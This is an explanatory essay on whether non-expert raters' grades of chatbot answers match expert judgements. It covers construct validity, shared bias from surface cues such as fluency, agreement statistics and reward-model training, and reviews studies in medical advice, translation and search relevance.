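# Whether Non-Expert Raters' Judgements Track the Quality Experts Intend to Grade

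## Intended quality, raters and preference labels

Companies that build chatbots and other language models pay or invite people to grade the models' answers. The companies use the grades to train models to give answers like those that scored well, and to rank finished models. Many graders have no training in the subject of the answers they grade, yet developers often want to know something that takes training to judge, such as whether medical advice is sound. How closely these grades match the ones experts would give is an empirical question, and it matters because training on the grades makes models produce more of what graders reward.

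Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. One answer is a plain yes, followed by a few tidy sentences about how the two drugs act on different systems in the body. The other is clumsier. It says that an occasional tablet may be fine for some people, but that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and the combination can harm the kidneys, especially in older people or anyone also taking a diuretic, so perhaps the person could ask a pharmacist about paracetamol instead. A pharmacist would immediately see that the second answer is right. A rater who has never heard of lisinopril has to choose between an answer that sounds confident and one that doesn't.

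### What a grade is supposed to measure

The developer here wants to measure medical soundness. This is the *intended construct*, the quality that the people running an evaluation want to measure. The term comes from the social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe constructs as abstractions that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. One of their examples is socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income as a stand-in for it, which works tolerably for many people but not for an artist with a low income and large inherited wealth. Jacobs and Wallach call the step from the idea to the procedure *operationalisation*, and every such step relies on assumptions. Using a rater's click on "better answer" to operationalise medical soundness assumes that the click depends on whether the advice is sound.

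*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. In the classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) thought the idea necessary wherever investigators have no criterion they accept as fully defining the quality. An arithmetic problem has such a criterion in its answer key. Much medical advice has nothing as clear, and literary merit has even less, so an expert's judgement usually serves as the criterion for both.

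Cronbach and Meehl were wary of that substitution. They imagined a psychologist using a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard to test whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid and, when asked about him, explains that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots might be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. An expert's grade is therefore another measurement, usually a better-informed one, but somebody still has to argue for its validity. An *expert* here is a rater with training or professional experience in the subject of the output, so the pharmacist is an expert on the knee question and a *non-expert rater* of a draft lease.

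Jacobs and Wallach distinguish *reliability* from validity with two borrowed questions: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. For human graders, the most important form of reliability is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which several raters give the same output the same grade, which researchers measure with several statistics. If a hundred raters who know nothing about lisinopril all chose the fluent answer, their grades would be perfectly reliable but invalid as a measure of medical soundness.

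A little algebra shows why extra raters don't help in that situation. Jacobs and Wallach start from height. Each reading of a ruler equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on the true height. Heights that people report on dating sites are another matter, since people tend to add to them, and averaging a thousand such reports gives a precise and inflated number. For a grade one can write

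r_n = q + b + e_n

where r_n is the grade from rater n, q is the quality the developer cares about, b is an error that all the raters make in the same direction, and e_n is whatever is peculiar to rater n. Averaging over more raters shrinks the e_n towards zero and leaves b where it was. That leftover b is *shared bias*. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow the political scientists Adcock and Collier in sorting errors the same way: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error one of validity.

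Agreement among non-experts is therefore weak evidence that they are measuring the right thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Two crowdworkers reading the same screen with the same general knowledge are using very similar methods. A crowdworker and a pharmacist with a drug reference open are using less similar ones, so agreement between their grades is stronger evidence. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. But Jacobs and Wallach point out that matching a measure that nobody has properly validated can give false comfort. If pharmacists also favoured confident prose, the two groups could agree because they shared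 that bias.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted evidence of *discriminant validity*, meaning that a score does not follow things it was never supposed to measure. Ratings had a poor record on this. They cite the "halo effect" that E. L. Thorndike described in 1920, when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence tracked ratings of their voices unreasonably closely. A similar problem today comes from *surface cues*, which are features that are easy to see and can sway a grade without being the intended construct. The most commonly suspected are length, fluency, formatting and a confident tone. If a grade for soundness goes up when someone rewrites the same advice more confidently, the grade partly measures confidence.

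### Who rates, and the questions they answer

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, treat the choice of raters as part of the measuring instrument, whereas developers often treat it as a matter of budget. The paper's running example is an evaluation that counts passages demeaning to particular social groups. Sociolinguists would bring skill at identifying linguistic patterns, members of the groups would bring experience of being demeaned, and crowdworkers would probably cost least but might need more training. Because each choice gives a different instrument, the results may differ.

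The non-expert raters in published research are typically crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, sometimes after a screening test. Contracted specialists work for intermediaries such as Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies and pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). According to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, one Mercor listing offered a psychiatry expert up to $350 an hour to write clinical scenarios and grade models' answers against medical standards, while general work such as reviewing AI search results pays about $50. A gap that large gives developers an obvious motive to use specialists sparingly.

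Other raters are unpaid. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where visitors type any question they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Users of commercial products also grade answers, often without thinking of it as grading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that when the company tries out a new model on a small share of ChatGPT users, it collects their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and their preferences between two answers shown side by side.

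Studies differ in what they ask raters as much as in which raters they use. Many ask for a single overall score, say from 1 to 5. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) call a single overall judgement, whether a rating or a ranking of two responses, the de facto standard for evaluating open-ended text. In their own study, they told one group of crowdworkers to score quality by whatever criteria they felt were important, which left each rater to decide what "quality" meant.

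In a *pairwise preference*, a rater says only which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Chiang and colleagues chose this method because they could not hold a large and changing crowd to one grading scale, and comparing two answers requires no scale. Raters who are unsure can also click "tie" or "both are bad" on their site. Neither option quite fits the rater in the lisinopril case, who can't tell which answer is better.

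The most specific option is a checklist of named errors. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers mark, yes or no, whether each output had any of ten faults: harmful content, poor fluency, going beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A checklist makes the intended construct explicit, but raters still need the knowledge to apply it. The answer that wrongly says the ibuprofen is safe would pass on fluency, repetition, formatting, relevance and most of the other items. It fails on factual error and arguably on harm, and a rater needs to know the pharmacology to judge those two.

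### From votes to scores

A heap of votes has to become numbers before anyone can rank or train a model with it. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every competitor a score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

With equal scores, the probability is one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer the fluent answer about ibuprofen, the best fit puts that answer roughly one point above the correct one.

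The formula uses only the differences between models' scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions, which is why Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. A high score therefore means that raters tended to choose a model's answers over those of other models, which they can do even when both answers are wrong. The formula also has no term for why a rater chose an answer.

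A leaderboard applies this to whole models. Chatbot Arena counts each vote as a win for one model over another, fits one score per model, and ranks the models by score. Since the scores are estimates, Chiang and colleagues also compute a margin of error for each and place a model below a rival only when the rival's lead exceeds the uncertainty.

Training needs a finer measure, one that can score an answer no human has seen. Developers get it from a *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number. They train it on pairs that humans have already compared, in most designs with the same formula. The reward model's numbers for answers A and B replace s_A and s_B, and training adjusts the reward model until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the chatbot then writes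 answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The raters take no part in this stage, but their judgements, which number from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand, steer the chatbot's answers to questions they never read.

Developers seldom train a model on human preference alone. OpenAI lists several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A developer with a reliable check on correctness can use it, so human grades matter most where no such check exists. Those tend to be the subjects that non-experts find hardest to judge.

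Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in this chain: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They worry mainly about value-laden questions, where a rater may have no settled view to report. Correctness and clinical soundness pose a further problem, because a rater can genuinely and consistently prefer the fluent answer, but that preference still doesn't measure whether the drugs are safe together.

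### Why a non-expert's grade may differ from an expert's

The simplest reason is that the rater lacks the knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what lisinopril does cannot grade the advice on its merits, but the task still requires a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues compare this to opinion surveys, in which people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When such raters all fall back on the same surface cues, which everyone can see on the screen, they produce a shared bias. Choosing at random would do only modest harm, because random errors cancel.

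A rater may instead be able to check an answer but *not spend the effort*. Looking up a drug interaction takes minutes, and a crowdworker who is paid per item and has more items waiting has reason to skip it. Hosking and colleagues expect annotators to look for shortcuts, which makes them more likely to judge by fluency or complexity than by factual accuracy, which takes work to verify. The resulting grade can look exactly like one from a rater who lacks the knowledge, but better pay or more time would help only the rater who could have found the answer.

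Other raters understand the answers well enough but value something else. A patient may prefer the reply that gives a clear instruction, or the kinder one, while a pharmacist grades for safety. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so testing for consistency won't reveal the difference. Researchers cause some of these differences themselves. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, studies often leave their criteria vague or undefined, and raters end up answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Wallach and colleagues describe a case from benchmarks of stereotyping, where crowdworkers without a precise definition had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Clearer instructions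 may correct a misreading, but they won't remove a real difference in what people want. When people do want different things, the expert's grade isn't obviously the one to aim for.

All of these causes produce the same recorded vote, so the vote alone isn't enough to tell which was at work. One way to find out is to give raters a drug reference and time to read it. Errors caused by ignorance or haste should then become less common, while raters who simply want a straight answer should still prefer one. Even then, the causes are hard to separate, because raters who know less about drugs need to do more work to check an answer, which makes them more tempted to skip checking.

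## How expert and non-expert grades are compared

Researchers usually compare non-experts' grades with experts' by having both groups grade the same outputs and then calculating a measure of agreement. There are several such measures, and they can give very different results for the same grades. When the experts are pharmacists, a figure of "80% agreement with experts" can describe non-experts who could do most of the pharmacists' grading or non-experts who could do none of it.

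### Yes-or-no grades

If a pharmacist and a crowdworker each read the same 100 chatbot answers about medicines and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, their *raw agreement* is the share of answers they mark the same way. This measure doesn't correct for chance, so two people who accept nearly every answer will have high raw agreement even if neither of them reads the answers.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

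κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the proportion of answers on which the two raters agreed. P_e is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If each rater accepts half of the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the same 80% gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

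| 100 answers, two raters | Both accept 50 | Both accept 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Only the pharmacist accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the crowdworker accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the pharmacist and the crowdworker each accept 90 answers, each rejects ten, and they never reject the same one. A developer who hired the crowdworker to catch dangerous advice would have missed all ten answers the pharmacist rejected.

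Medical evaluations often run into this problem, because most answers from a good model meet most of the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark in which physicians check answers against lists of criteria, therefore uses *macro-F1*. For each label, the F1 score is twice the number of answers to which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

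Other researchers think Cohen's correction is too harsh. *Randolph's kappa* sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, whatever labels the raters used, so it stays at 0.60 in both columns of the table. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, chose it for a study of physicians because they thought it captured agreement among experts better. That's reasonable if nearly all the answers really are acceptable, but two raters who accepted every answer without reading it would score a perfect 1.

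Kappa also counts every disagreement the same way, whether the rater accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. Suppose the pharmacist accepts 50 of the 100 answers and grades all 100 correctly. One crowdworker accepts the same 50 plus 20 of the bad ones, while a stricter crowdworker accepts none of the bad answers but rejects 20 good ones. In both cases, raw agreement with the pharmacist is 80% and kappa is 0.60. But the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct, differs in a way that matters for drug advice. It is 40% for the lenient crowdworker and zero for the strict one.

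*Krippendorff's alpha* extends kappa to any number of raters. It allows for missing grades and, on a scale, can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels, so lopsided labels affect it much as they affect kappa. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students in political science, separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text dealt with commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37, and 75% of the time on whether a text concerned the art of rulership, with an alpha of 0.36. Fewer than 14% of the labels in the commercial task were positive, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically when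 positives are so few. A low alpha on a rare label may therefore mean that the sample was too small to judge the raters.

### Scores on a scale

When graders give scores, say from 0 to 100, researchers often report a *rank correlation*. The most common, Spearman's, replaces each score with its place in the order and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 to 1. It therefore doesn't show whether one grader is more generous than another. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared an automated grader with human experts on business cases and found a rank correlation of 0.54. The automated grader was also 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. Adding 30 points to every automated score would have left the correlation unchanged. Such leniency is harmless if a developer only wants to know which answers are better, but it matters a good deal if answers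 scoring above 70 go to customers.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can take generosity into account. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_residual)

V_raters is the variation from some raters being stricter than others across all answers. V_residual is the remaining variation, such as one rater's particular dislike of one answer. Leaving out V_raters gives a "consistency" version, which is unaffected by these overall differences in strictness.

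The numerator of the ICC is the variance in the answers' quality, so the ICC depends on what people rate as well as on who rates it. Suppose the raters are all equally strict and their residual variance is 0.25. If they grade answers of mixed quality, with a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the same raters grade uniformly good answers, with a variance of 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17.

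Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this in *Offline-First Quantized AI*. They built a phone assistant for questions about pregnancy and newborn care in Nigeria, and clinicians gave 150 of its answers a mean score of 3.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. All three reviewers agreed that 149 of the answers had no critical error. Yet the ICC for safety was 0.04, and the highest of the five ICCs, for clarity, was only 0.31.

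Besides crowding at the top of the scale, differences in strictness lowered some of the ICCs, as Okenla and colleagues rightly say. For completeness, one reviewer gave an average of 2.63 while the other two gave 3.97. Removing the effect of strictness, using the study's published variance breakdown, raises the ICC for completeness from 0.07 to about 0.17 and the one for safety from 0.04 to about 0.06, so strictness explains little of the result for safety. It explains almost nothing for clarity, where the three reviewers' averages were 3.98, 3.93 and 3.98. They all thought nearly every answer was clear, which left hardly any differences between answers for them to agree about. Because the ICC for safety is so low, nobody could use the safety scores to pick out the less safe answers.

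### What more raters can fix

None of these statistics involves the intended construct itself. To see how agreement relates to it, one can split the shared bias of the previous section into a surface cue and the weight that raters give it:

R = aQ + bS + e

R, Q and e stand for the grade, the quality and the rater's own noise, as before, and S is the surface cue. The weights a and b say how strongly the rater responds to Q and to S. If Q, S and e are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average grade of n such raters correlates with Q at

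a / √(a² + b² + 1/n)

If raters respond equally to quality and to the cue (a = b = 0.5), a single rater's grade correlates 0.41 with quality. Averaging ten raters' grades raises the correlation to 0.65, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 0.71.

Agreement between panels improves much faster as the panels grow. The grades of two of these raters correlate at 0.33, the averages of two panels of ten correlate at 0.83, and the averages of two infinite panels would be identical. Half of the variation in those identical averages would still come from the surface cue. A study that reported only the agreement between panels would make the larger panel look like a nearly complete solution.

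Non-experts compare far better with experts when no surface cue sways them all in the same direction. Suppose an expert responds fully to quality and ignores the cue (a = 1, b = 0) but is as noisy as each non-expert. The expert's grade then correlates 0.71 with quality. If the non-experts also ignore the cue but respond half as strongly to quality (a = 0.5, b = 0), four of them together match that correlation. If they instead give the cue a weight of 0.5 (a = 0.5, b = 0.5), even a thousand of them together fall just short of it. Two experts together reach 0.82, which no number of non-experts who follow the cue this much can reach.

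In a well-known favourable case, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether cheap labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk could stand in for expert ones on five tasks: recognising emotion in text, judging how similar words are, deciding whether one statement follows from another, putting events in order, and working out which sense of a word a writer meant. They reported high agreement between the workers and the experts' existing labels on all five. These tasks mostly call for an ordinary command of English, which the workers had. It's also hard to think of a cue that would push all of them towards the same wrong sense of a word, so most of their errors should average out.

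Quality and surface cues may also be correlated. If better answers tend to be better written, so that Q and S correlate at 0.5, the infinite panel's correlation with quality rises from 0.71 to 0.87. The increase comes from fluency being a better guide to quality, not from raters knowing more, and it lasts only as long as the models that write well also give good advice.

Researchers can't observe quality (Q) directly, so they compare the non-expert's grades with an expert's, which are noisy too. In the model, a single non-expert who gives the cue a weight of 0.5 correlates at only 0.29 with a single expert, but two experts correlate at only 0.50 with each other. This level of agreement among experts is the *expert ceiling*, the benchmark for non-experts' agreement with experts. A standard correction divides 0.29 by the square root of 0.50, which gives 0.41, the non-expert's actual correlation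 with Q.

The correction works only if experts don't share the non-experts' bias. Suppose the expert also gives the surface cue a weight of 0.5. The expert's correlation with quality then falls from 0.71 to 0.67, but the non-expert's correlation with the expert rises from 0.29 to 0.41 because they now share a bias. A study can't rule out shared bias from the grades alone. It needs an outside check, such as an answer key or an experiment that changes an answer's style but not its content.

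### Single answers and whole models

*Item-level agreement* is how closely experts' and non-experts' grades match on individual outputs, and *system-level agreement* is how closely their rankings of whole models match. One can be high while the other is low.

Crowd errors that cancel out don't change which model ranks higher, but even a few can reverse the ranking if they all favour one model. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions, and experts prefer A's answer on 52. A crowd agrees with the experts on 95 questions but prefers B on the other five, where the experts preferred A. Item-level agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90, yet the crowd prefers B overall by 53 to 47. Now suppose that experts prefer A on 60 questions and the crowd disagrees with them on 40, twenty in each direction. Item-level agreement is only 60% and kappa is 0.17, but the crowd also prefers A overall by 60 to 40.

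Surface cues tend to produce errors of the second kind, because a model's style is often consistent across its answers. If B writes longer answers than A on nearly every question and raters like length, their votes are biased toward B on nearly every question. In the rater model with a = b = 0.5, if A leads by 0.2 on quality and B leads by 0.5 on the cue, B's average grade exceeds A's by 0.15, and collecting more votes would make this wrong ranking look more certain rather than correct it.

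System-level agreement is also more likely to occur by chance when a study covers few models. With three models, random grades reproduce the experts' exact ranking one time in six.

Ratings by diabetes specialists show that experts can rate one source clearly higher than another on average while agreeing only weakly about single answers. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior specialists answered patients' questions about glucose readings, then rated one another's answers and a chatbot's without being told who had written each one. Three specialists rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58. For single answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.27 for one rater's overall score and 0.53 for the average of three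 raters' scores.

Even the modest single-rater ICC of 0.27 came partly from the gap between the chatbot's ratings and the clinicians'. The ICC was 0.15 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians'. The specialists broadly favoured the chatbot but agreed little on which particular answers were good. A developer could cite these ratings as evidence of what specialists prefer on average, but a single specialist's scores would be almost pure noise as labels for training a reward model to distinguish one clinician's answer from another's.

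The specialists agreed least on clinical accuracy, the quality one would most want a specialist to judge, with an ICC of 0.09 against 0.32 for empathy. This doesn't prove that diabetes specialists judge empathy better than accuracy, because the chatbot's lead was nearly twice as large on empathy, which gave the raters more variation to agree about. But one specialist's accuracy score for an answer was a poor guide to the score a colleague would give it.

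### When the two groups answer different questions

A comparison of raters is fair only if they get the same task. Bologna and colleagues show how much the task can matter even among raters of the same kind. They hired six physicians through a freelance marketplace to grade answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had three answers, one from a physician and two from the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The raters judged correctness, relevance and disclosure of risks, taking half of their assigned answers as a whole and the other half one highlighted sentence at a time.

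Raters who saw whole answers scored the physicians' answers lowest for correctness, at 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. When the raters judged sentences from the same answers, the physicians' scored highest, at 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's.

Bologna and colleagues suspect that answer length affected the ratings. The physicians' answers were the shortest on average and Llama's the longest, and a rater who sees only one sentence can't be impressed by the length of the whole answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the lengths. A rater who sees the whole answer may also mark it down for leaving something out, which a rater can't judge from a single sentence.

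If researchers had given the sentences to physicians and the whole answers to patients, they would have found a large disagreement about which source was most correct. They could easily have blamed the patients' lack of training, even though physicians alone can produce both sets of scores. The same confusion can arise when experts grade "accuracy" against a written guide and crowdworkers pick the "better" answer, because any gap between the groups then reflects both a difference in knowledge and a difference in the question.

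The level of agreement among physicians, and so the expert ceiling, also depends on what they are asked and which answers they grade. On correctness, their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences. On relevance, it fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, presumably because it's hard to judge whether a sentence is relevant without considering the rest of the answer.

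### How far experts agree among themselves

Experts agree almost perfectly when the judgement has been reduced to a checklist of facts. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, 99.8% of pairs of raters gave the same verdict on a given criterion. The criteria included whether a computed value fell within a tolerance and whether a required field was present. Whoever wrote the checklist had already made the hard judgement about what makes professional work good, so agreement in applying the checklist is not evidence that the checklist itself is good.

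Agreement is lower when experts have to interpret the criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, includes nearly 61,000 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which puts chance agreement at about 65%, so the implied kappa is a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite the 55% to 75% agreement between physicians that HealthBench's developers reported. Raw agreement in the same data is about 78%, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation.

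A few unusual physicians don't explain the disagreements. Physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case. Their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so this figure also includes differences between good and bad answers on which the physicians agreed. Their abstract therefore goes too far in treating the case as the main source of disagreement. This problem doesn't affect the 2.4% figure for leniency.

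They did find one cause that a developer could address. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high as when it had no uncertainty. Uncertainty in medicine itself didn't change the odds. Apparently physicians can agree that an answer should admit that nobody knows, but they fill in missing facts differently. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written cases would leave most of it in place.

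Disagreement between experts is hard to explain by haste alone. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on economically valuable work, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation and spent more than an hour on each comparison, on average. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice, chance agreement is 50%, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader was 16 points above. The grader therefore had about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, whereas the ratio of the raw percentages is 93%.

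Training raters together doesn't necessarily close the gap either. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. The human graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* gave scores within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of pairs.

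The ceiling on agreement also depends on whether the comparison is with one expert or several. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), human experts agreed with one another 82.2% of the time when grading plans for analysing health data. An automated grader agreed with individual experts 82.4% of the time and with their majority vote 86.9% of the time. A majority vote is easier to match because it removes some of the noise in individual experts' grades, so comparing 86.9% with 82.2% overstates the grader's performance relative to the experts. The same would happen with crowdworkers if a study measured their agreement with a panel's verdict and then compared it with the agreement between single experts.

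Average agreement can hide a large difference between easy and hard cases. To check their own labels, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science, two for texts on climate security and three for texts on fiscal policy. Each specialist labelled 20 texts, the ten on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second, and chance would account for most of the 60%. The sample is tiny and the texts come from the two extremes, so the size of the drop won't carry over to ordinary material. Still, the specialists disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, which would be surprising if the models disagreed only because they lacked knowledge.

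Crowdworkers labelled the same texts. On the easy ones, they matched the specialists 68% of the time, 25 points below the specialists' agreement with each other. On the hard ones, they matched the specialists 66% of the time, slightly more often than the specialists matched each other. The gap between crowdworkers and specialists was therefore clear on the easy texts, but the specialists agreed too little on the hard ones to provide much of a standard for comparison.

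The three PhD students were not specialists in either topic, but on the easy texts they agreed with the specialists 90% of the time. Much of the crowdworkers' shortfall may therefore come from inattention or a lack of general training in political science, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues also made the rules for one confusing task clearer, which raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 without any change in their expertise.

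### Expert grades as the truth

Many studies treat the expert label as correct and count every non-expert departure from it as an error. This is a reasonable working assumption when experts agree and share no obvious bias, but not when they disagree. If two pharmacists give different labels, a crowdworker who agrees with one of them is marked right or wrong depending on whose label the study used. Using the majority label of three experts only hides the disagreement. Researchers who keep each expert's grade can at least report results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they didn't.

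Expert grades are still useful when experts disagree, because much of the disagreement behaves like noise that averaging removes. Guo and colleagues nearly doubled their ICC by combining three specialists' grades. A small panel can therefore be a much better standard than any one of its members. But if Bologna and colleagues are right about length, physicians can have a shared bias too, and adding more of them to the panel wouldn't remove it.

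Some disagreement probably isn't error. When two investors disagree about the size of a market, for example, it's not clear that either of them is wrong. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They first gave the model each expert's professional background, then added the expert's own account of how they scored. Adding the account improved the imitation for one expert, made no difference for another and worsened it for the other seven. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts judge partly by criteria they can't put into words. That may be so, but the experts wrote their accounts after scoring, and a larger model might have made better use of them.

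A fairer test of non-experts checks whether they disagree with the experts more often than the experts disagree with each other, on the same outputs and the same question. If the two rates match, the study has found no sign that expertise mattered. But the test has to include outputs on which experts agree. The crowdworkers would have passed on the hard political texts alone, 66% against 60%, even though their results on the easy texts showed they weren't ready to do the grading.

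## Studies in which both groups grade answers that can be right or wrong

### Search results and translations

To compare search engines, researchers collect a set of search topics, pay people to mark which documents are relevant to each topic, and reuse those marks for years. In *Relevance Assessment* (2008), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues asked whether it matters who does the marking. Their "gold" judges were experts in the search task and had written the topics. "Silver" judges were experts in the task but had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers.

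The groups agreed poorly on which documents were relevant, but the search engines' scores varied much less. The differences in scores were small but consistent, and they changed the engines' relative performance enough that Bailey and colleagues doubted whether bronze judges could replace gold ones. Some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with training, because even another expert has to guess what the person who wrote a topic was hoping to find.

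Anyone who reads both languages can spot a mangled sentence, which made machine translation seem better suited to crowdworkers, but systems produce fewer such sentences as they improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) raises this problem about a 2018 claim that a translation system had matched professional translators. The claim relied on ratings from bilingual crowdworkers, and the studies that supported using crowdworkers had tested them on older systems. If raters see no significant difference between a machine's translation and a professional's, the two may be equally good, or the raters may be unable to see the difference.

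Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-score the top systems from a 2020 competition run by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Crowdworkers had already scored these systems. The professionals marked individual errors and could read the whole document around each sentence. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics, which score translations without a human rater, did better than the crowdworkers.

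The new ranking could be due to the professionals' training or to their task, which was also different. Errors are harder to overlook when the job is to find them one at a time, and crowdworkers with the same instructions might have agreed more with the professionals.

WMT has since adopted error marking more widely. In its 2024 general translation task, annotators highlighted the errors in each translation before giving it an overall score. Developers testing language models on specialist work now often hire specialists from the outset, as OpenAI did for GDPval and HealthBench. Ordinary users still supply the votes on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena.

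### Medical answers and lay readers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared lay readers' verdicts on medical answers with physicians'. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians then said "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. The 56% of answers that received no "no" and at most two "maybes" counted as high accuracy, and the rest counted as low.

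For the main experiment, the researchers chose 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 that HealthTap's doctors had written. Ninety-six online participants each read ten of these at random, without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. If every low-accuracy answer was wrong, the participants' false positive rate was 87%.

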